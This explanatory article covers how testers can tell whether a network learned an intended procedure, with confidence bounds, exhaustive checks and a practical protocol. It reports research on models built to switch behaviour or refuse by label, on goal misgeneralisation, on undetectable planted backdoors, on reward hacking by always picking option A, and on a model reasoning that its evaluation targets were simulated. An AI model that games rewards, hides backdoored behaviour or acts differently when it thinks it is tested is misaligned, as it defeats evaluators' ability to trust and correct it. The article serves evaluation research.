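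Huang and colleagues compared the two standards. In general, the better a feature did in interventions, the better it predicted whether the model's answers were correct. But this relationship did not hold among features with nearly perfect intervention scores. Some features in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them properly whether or not it later makes a mistake. Huang and colleagues suggest using prediction as an additional test when two features do equally well in interventions.

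The standards apply to different questions, and a tester can combine them by predicting what an intervention will do on an unfamiliar input. For the line-breaking model, the tester could insert "@@" into a line and prevent the counting heads from attending to it. If Gurnee and colleagues' account is right, the model should then break the line in the correct place again. If it still makes the mistake, "@@" must be disturbing the model in some other way.

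## What test results show about whether the intended procedure was learned

Suppose a developer wants a network to learn full carrying and trains it on three-digit sums. By accident, no column that adds up to nine ever receives a carried 1, and the developer declares only sums of this kind as the specification. The network gets them all right. A tester then asks for 445 + 555, and the network answers 900. The tester can reason as follows:

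1. A network that runs full carrying on this sum answers 1000.
2. The network answered 900.
3. It therefore did not run full carrying on this sum.

The result on 445 + 555 refutes the claim that the network runs full carrying on all inputs. Because this sum is outside the network's specification, the network may still run full carrying on every input within the specification. To reject that possibility too, the tester has to assume that the network uses the same algorithm on all inputs.

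If the network answers 1000 instead, the tester can eliminate the neighbour rule, which predicts 900, but not other rules that predict 1000. For example, the network might check only the two columns to the right for a carry. That rule is correct for every three-digit sum, but it gives 59000 for 24445 + 35555, where full carrying gives 60000.

Each further verdict needs an assumption that the test itself does not check:

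| Verdict | Extra assumption | Main reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| It failed, so it doesn't run full carrying on ordinary sums either | The network uses one algorithm throughout | Researchers have built models that change their behaviour when only a label changes |
| It failed, so it carries wrongly | The network can read the input | Some addition networks fail on longer numbers even when there is nothing to carry |
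| It passed, so it runs full carrying | The list of candidates is complete | For any finite set of tests, someone can construct a different procedure that passes |

### Models that switch procedures

The bracket networks with a leftover first-symbol circuit suggested that a network may use one rule on ordinary inputs and another on strange ones. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built language models that do this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*.

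The researchers first trained Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on 1,500 example answers to multiple-choice questions. Each question began with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". The answers came from two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the opposite. After this training, the model answered as each character about half the time.

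The researchers then rewarded correct answers only on questions with label A. The model began to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 40 to 63 percent, and its accuracy under label B fell from 40 percent to zero, although the questions were the same. A tester who saw only the answers under label B would wrongly conclude that the model could not do the task.

In another version, instead of refusing, the characters answered with the letter after the correct one, or with A when the correct answer was D. A tester could identify this faulty procedure exactly from the answers under label B and still be wrong about the answers under label A.

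These models show that the assumption that a network learned a single algorithm can fail badly, but not how often it fails in ordinary training. Barzdukas and colleagues do not expect natural failures to resemble their examples closely. They also analysed an idealised learner that adjusts how often it uses each of several fixed procedures. The learner gradually stops using procedures that earn less than the highest reward. If two procedures both earn the highest reward, it increasingly favours the one it used more at the start. A small early advantage could therefore decide between two rules that fit the training data equally well.

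A strange input can itself make a model think it is being tested. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated as part of its evaluation.

### When nobody specified a right answer

People disagree about whether a network's answer to an out-of-specification input can count as an error. One view is that the developer's intention determines the correct answer, whatever the training data contained. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) take this view in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* for a counting task that they call histogram. The network must replace each number in a list with the number of times it occurs, so that [1, 5, 1, 2] becomes [2, 1, 2, 1]. They define the correct answers independently of the training labels. A list of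 seven 4s therefore requires seven 7s, and any other answer is an error, even if no training list contained the same number seven times.

The opposing view is that a network can be wrong only about something its developers had decided. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent (a network that chooses actions) to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89 percent of the time, excluding cases in which the red line blocked the way to it. Training had rewarded colour and shape together, so the agent had no indication of which one mattered. Langosco and colleagues call this a failure only if the developers meant the agent to collect lines.

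The first view fits addition better because the rule for adding covers every pair of numbers. The second fits the maze better because "go to the yellow line" does not specify what to do when there is no yellow line. A developer can avoid much of the dispute by stating before the test what the intended answer is, or that there isn't one.

A network's answers can identify a rule whether or not its training specified the correct answer. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, then gave them a choice between two objects. The training did not determine how they should choose, but their preferences were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of held-out pairs.

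### The same problem with goals

Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent still played competently but pursued a goal they had not intended.

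The candidate goals "reach the coin" and "move right" lead to the same behaviour in every training level. Another candidate is "go to the tall wall", since the coin stood next to one. Further tests by Langosco and colleagues favoured "move right" over "go to the tall wall". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of best policies in every training distribution.

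An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so testers need a baseline. Langosco and colleagues measured how often their agent would have touched an invisible coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent, so the standard agent's score is weak evidence that it was often pursuing the coin. The small difference could come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

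Changing the training levels reduced the ambiguity. Placing the coin at a random location in 2 percent of them greatly improved the results. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of each level learned to collect coins anywhere.

Brown and Young found that earlier stages of training also affect an agent's preferences. They trained most of their agents on one goal object and then on another, and preferences from the first stage persisted even for features that the second object lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably. Two agents trained on the same objects in different orders can therefore respond differently to the same test.

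Researchers disagree about how much these experiments show about advanced AI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that some goal misgeneralisation may escape detection, but argues that many of the examples depend on very simple systems and that none comes close to the misgeneralisation that arguments about catastrophe require. This is a reason for caution about how serious such failures will be, but the ambiguity can still arise in any system whose training data fit two goals.

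### How much a clean record is worth

If a network fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs in some distribution, the probability that it passes *n* independent random tests is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on *p* with 95 percent confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the true failure rate is 0.3 percent, because any higher rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of producing no failures. One failure in 1,000 tests raises the limit to about 0.47 percent.

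This limit applies only to the distribution from which the tests were drawn, and the choice of distribution can matter a lot. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke ran one of their histogram-task networks on all 335,922 lists of one to seven numbers, with six possible values for each number. It failed on 42 of them, or 0.0125 percent. A thousand lists drawn uniformly at random from the full set would have an 88 percent chance of missing every failure, and a tester would need about 24,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

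All 42 failures were on lists in which some number occurred six or seven times. There are only 222 such lists, so ten chosen at random would have an 88 percent chance of including a failure. A tester who suspected that the network had trouble with large counts would learn more from testing ten of these lists than from a thousand general tests.

The limit also gives no direct information about the algorithm. A rule whose output differs from the intended rule's on 0.01 percent of inputs will usually pass 1,000 random tests, however different its steps are.

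### Behaviour that no efficient test can find

Someone who controls the training can hide a failure far more thoroughly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a network for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it change any decision by slightly altering the application, perhaps by changing the last few digits of the requested amount.

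Their construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the public key can check. The company adds a part that treats some of the network's input as a message and some as its signature. If the signature is valid, this part changes the network's answer. Otherwise, the network behaves exactly as it did before.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such a backdoor exists for every training procedure. No efficient black-box test, which only submits inputs and reads the outputs, can find even one input on which the altered network differs from the original. Seeing some of the company's altered applications does not help the bank produce a new one.

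The theorem has three important conditions:

- One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography assumes them.
- The trainer plants the behaviour deliberately.
- The tester has a realistic amount of computing time, which may grow only as a fixed power of the size of the problem. A tester with unlimited time could try every input.

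The basic construction does not hide the part of the network that checks signatures, so someone who examines the weights might notice it. A separate theorem shows that, for certain simple networks with one hidden layer, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient method can detect, even with all the weights and training data. The trainer follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve.

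*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker has less power if the secret can enter the network only through the labels of training examples. A training procedure that can install a hidden rule this way is also a way to learn the rule, so a defender who knows the procedure and has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rerun it and recover a good approximation of the rule. The attacker therefore cannot use labels to install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

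Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together. When the secret was such that recovering the rule meant solving a standard hard problem in cryptography, both rates stayed at chance.

A rule that a network accidentally learns from labelled examples is therefore unlikely to be protected by a digital signature. But the behaviour it produces can still be very rare, and Kaneko's defender needs labelled examples of the hidden behaviour, which a tester who has never seen it does not have.

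### Checking everything, or proving a bound

A tester can run every input in the specification instead of a sample. This determines whether the network gives the right answers on those inputs, but not how it gets them, as the modular-addition networks showed. The compute needed also grows quickly, because each extra number in a histogram list multiplies the number of possible lists by six.

Software can sometimes search for errors without running every input. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke translated their networks into logical formulas and used a solver to look for an input whose output broke the specification. They accepted a counterexample only after running the program on it. For a harder version of the histogram task, the solver took about 100 minutes to check lists of six numbers. It did not finish checking lists of seven within eight hours, so the researchers ran the program on all 279,936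 of them instead.

Another approach is to use an explanation of the network to prove a minimum accuracy for it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers, which they trained with different seeds to return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million possible lists of four such numbers.

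The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as one that is 1 smaller. A list such as 49, 49, 49, 50 is hard because the three 49s together get almost as much attention as the 50.

Gross and colleagues wrote proofs that used different amounts of this explanation. The table gives the average results for the 151 networks:

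| Method of proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof needs only about a four-millionth of the calculations, but it cannot rule out errors on nearly 800,000 lists. The guarantees become weaker because the explanation does not account for everything in the network. The proof has to cover the case where the unexplained parts, which look like noise, combine in the most harmful way possible. Worst-case errors can grow quickly from one component to the next even when the actual noise is small.

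With this method, a wrong explanation cannot produce a false guarantee. The calculation gives a valid lower limit on accuracy for any network of the same design, so a poor explanation only makes the limit too low to be useful. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends judging explanations by such proofs, with credit for both a tight limit and a short proof. But even a good limit only concerns accuracy, and two different algorithms could both satisfy it.

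Later work has extended the approach without removing its main difficulty. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to build a proof from the features found by a crosscoder, a tool for breaking down a network's activity. The guarantee weakens when several features affect the same neuron. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a search for circuits that provably agree with a network throughout a continuous region of inputs. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), both kinds of work still deal with small models.

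*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) comes closer to checking a candidate algorithm. A solver tests whether a circuit taken from a transformer makes the same decisions as a reference program on every input in a declared set, and it may return a counterexample. After attempts to find suitable circuits in trained networks failed, the researchers built circuits they could verify. Their method does not verify whole language models.

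### Networks that people can read as programs

Developers can also design a network so that its calculations are readable from the start. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) introduced transformers that software can convert into Python code after training. Each attention head follows an explicit matching rule, and other components work as lookup tables. On short inputs, the programs scored above 99 percent on five of seven tasks. They fell further behind ordinary transformers on longer inputs, and the gap exceeded 50 percentage points in the hardest setting.

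Lee, Oozeer and Quirke trained programs of this kind on nine tasks and examined what accuracy scores had hidden. One problem was the scoring method. The best initial program for ranking numbers by frequency got 83 percent of individual output symbols right but only 16 percent of complete answers. For addition, the figures were 75 and 3 percent.

The best histogram program got every list in its test sample right, but for a list of seven 4s it output 6 at every position. Reading the code showed that the program counted the seven 4s correctly but could output only the numbers 1 to 6, because no training example had required a 7. The answer alone would not have distinguished this fault from an inability to count past six.

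The missing label didn't explain every failure. The network with 42 failures, which had the same design but a different seed, could answer 6 but still failed on 36 lists that required a 6. The researchers added more training examples with large counts and retrained the network from five seeds. All five were right on all 335,922 lists.

Even then, the procedure was more complicated than counting and reporting the result. The researchers traced how one retrained program handled the list of seven 4s. Its count of seven, taken alone, favoured the answer 6 over 7. The program also added up the counts at all seven positions to get 49, and that total changed the answer to 7. The program was right on every list in the specification, but a person writing a counting program would be unlikely to add up the counts this way.

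The frequency task was much harder to understand. For [1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4], the answer should be [4, 3, 1], with the most common number first. The original program returned [4, 4, 1]. At the second position, its other calculations slightly favoured 3, but a correct count of the 4s then lowered the score for 3 by 8.6 and the score for 4 by only 1.4. A program trained on more examples with ties returned [4, 1, 1], again after a correct count had moved the decision towards the wrong answer.

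Lee, Oozeer and Quirke could explain these errors, but they did not recover the full ranking algorithm of either program, even though they could read every line. Each program has more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components, whose results affect one another.

Readable code extracted from a network may also behave differently from the network itself. A component can blend several choices during training, which gradually forces it to pick one. One addition network got 90.5 percent of complete answers right while its choices were still blended, but the Python program extracted from it at that point got 14.2 percent right.

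Fixing a known failure did not always teach the general rule either. For sorting, the researchers added training examples with many repeated numbers. All five retrained networks then handled the lists of six identical numbers correctly, but their average number of failures over all 19,530 possible lists rose from 11 to 48.

### What carries over to large models

A whole language model cannot be checked exhaustively, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens. A developer may still be able to isolate a small component and check it on every input, as Mohsenvand did with the one-column adder. The confidence limit applies to a model of any size, because it requires only random inputs and a way to recognise failures.

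Distinguishing inputs also work on language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on four-option school mathematics questions whose correct answer was always A. The models could earn the full reward by solving the problem or by choosing A. The researchers then tested them on new questions with the options shuffled.

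Many of the models had learned to choose A. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose it 99 percent of the time and got 26 percent of questions right, compared with about 67 percent when it was trained on questions with shuffled options. Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94 percent of the time. Larger Qwen2.5 models kept most of their accuracy after the same training, so the researchers could not have predicted the outcome from the training data alone.

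The models' written working shows that they sometimes chose A even when they could do the mathematics. Another language model judged that in 66 percent of Qwen2.5-3B's answers, the working supported the correct solution but the model selected a wrong option. A stricter check of the last number in the working put the figure at 19 percent. The exact rate is uncertain, but by both measures such cases were far more common than after training with shuffled options.

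Mishra and colleagues also ran a control in which models chose between a harmful option and honest work, with the positions of the two options swapped. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful option 84 percent of the time when it was at A and never when it was at B, so the model was choosing by position rather than content. The control used a single prompt, but without the swap a tester might have concluded that the training had made the model malicious.

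Further training on shuffled questions restored some models but left traces of the old rule in others. Two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on roughly 84 percent of 50 questions about other subjects. Further training that works on the training task may therefore leave the old rule active on other questions.

These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers designed the training to be ambiguous. In a large model's ordinary training, it is harder to list the possible rules and to tell which inputs fall outside the specification. This weakens the conclusions from a pass more than those from a failure, because one wrong answer still refutes the claim that a model follows a procedure exactly on all inputs.

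### A practical protocol

Before running the network, the tester should write down:

- **The specification.** State which inputs it includes, and what the right answer is for each test outside it. If there is no right answer, say so.
- **The claim.** "Runs full carrying on all sums" and "runs full carrying on sums of up to three digits" need different evidence.
- **The candidates and their predictions.** Record each candidate's answer to every test, and include "some other rule" on the list.
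- **The tests.** Give the number of tests, the distribution they come from and the error rate that would count as a failure.
- **The training history.** List every stage in order, with the seeds.

Tests should include both randomly sampled inputs and inputs that target likely weaknesses. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* suggests using what researchers know about a model's internal workings to design difficult tests for it. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes judging a model on measures of the intended behaviour that were not used in training, as well as on new examples of those that were. A developer who retrains a network after a failure should therefore leave at least one kind of test out of the retraining.

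The following controls address the most common misreadings:

- **Can the network read the input?** Use inputs of the same length and format that do not require the disputed step, such as long sums without carries.
- **Is it just confused?** Include unusual inputs on which all the candidates agree.
- **Could it succeed by accident?** Measure how often a procedure that ignores the goal would succeed, as with the invisible coin.
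- **Is it responding to position or wording?** Swap the options or change the label and leave everything else the same.
- **Does the test work?** Run it on a program known to use the candidate algorithm. If an attack fails to transfer, also try a version of that program with slightly imprecise arithmetic.
- **Does the result depend on the seed?** Repeat the test on several trained copies.

The report should give the answers in full, including the wrong ones, and separate the results by type of input. It should list which candidate procedures the results ruled out and which they did not. For language models, it should also include bad behaviour that occurred when the model's reasoning described the situation as a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence, partly because Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were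 simulated.

A suitable conclusion for an adder that passed would be: "The network made no errors on 1,000 random pairs of three-digit numbers, so its error rate on such pairs is below 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. It also gave the correct answer, 1000, for 445 + 555, which rules out the neighbour rule on that sum. A rule that looks two columns to the right would give the same results, and we have not tested longer numbers."
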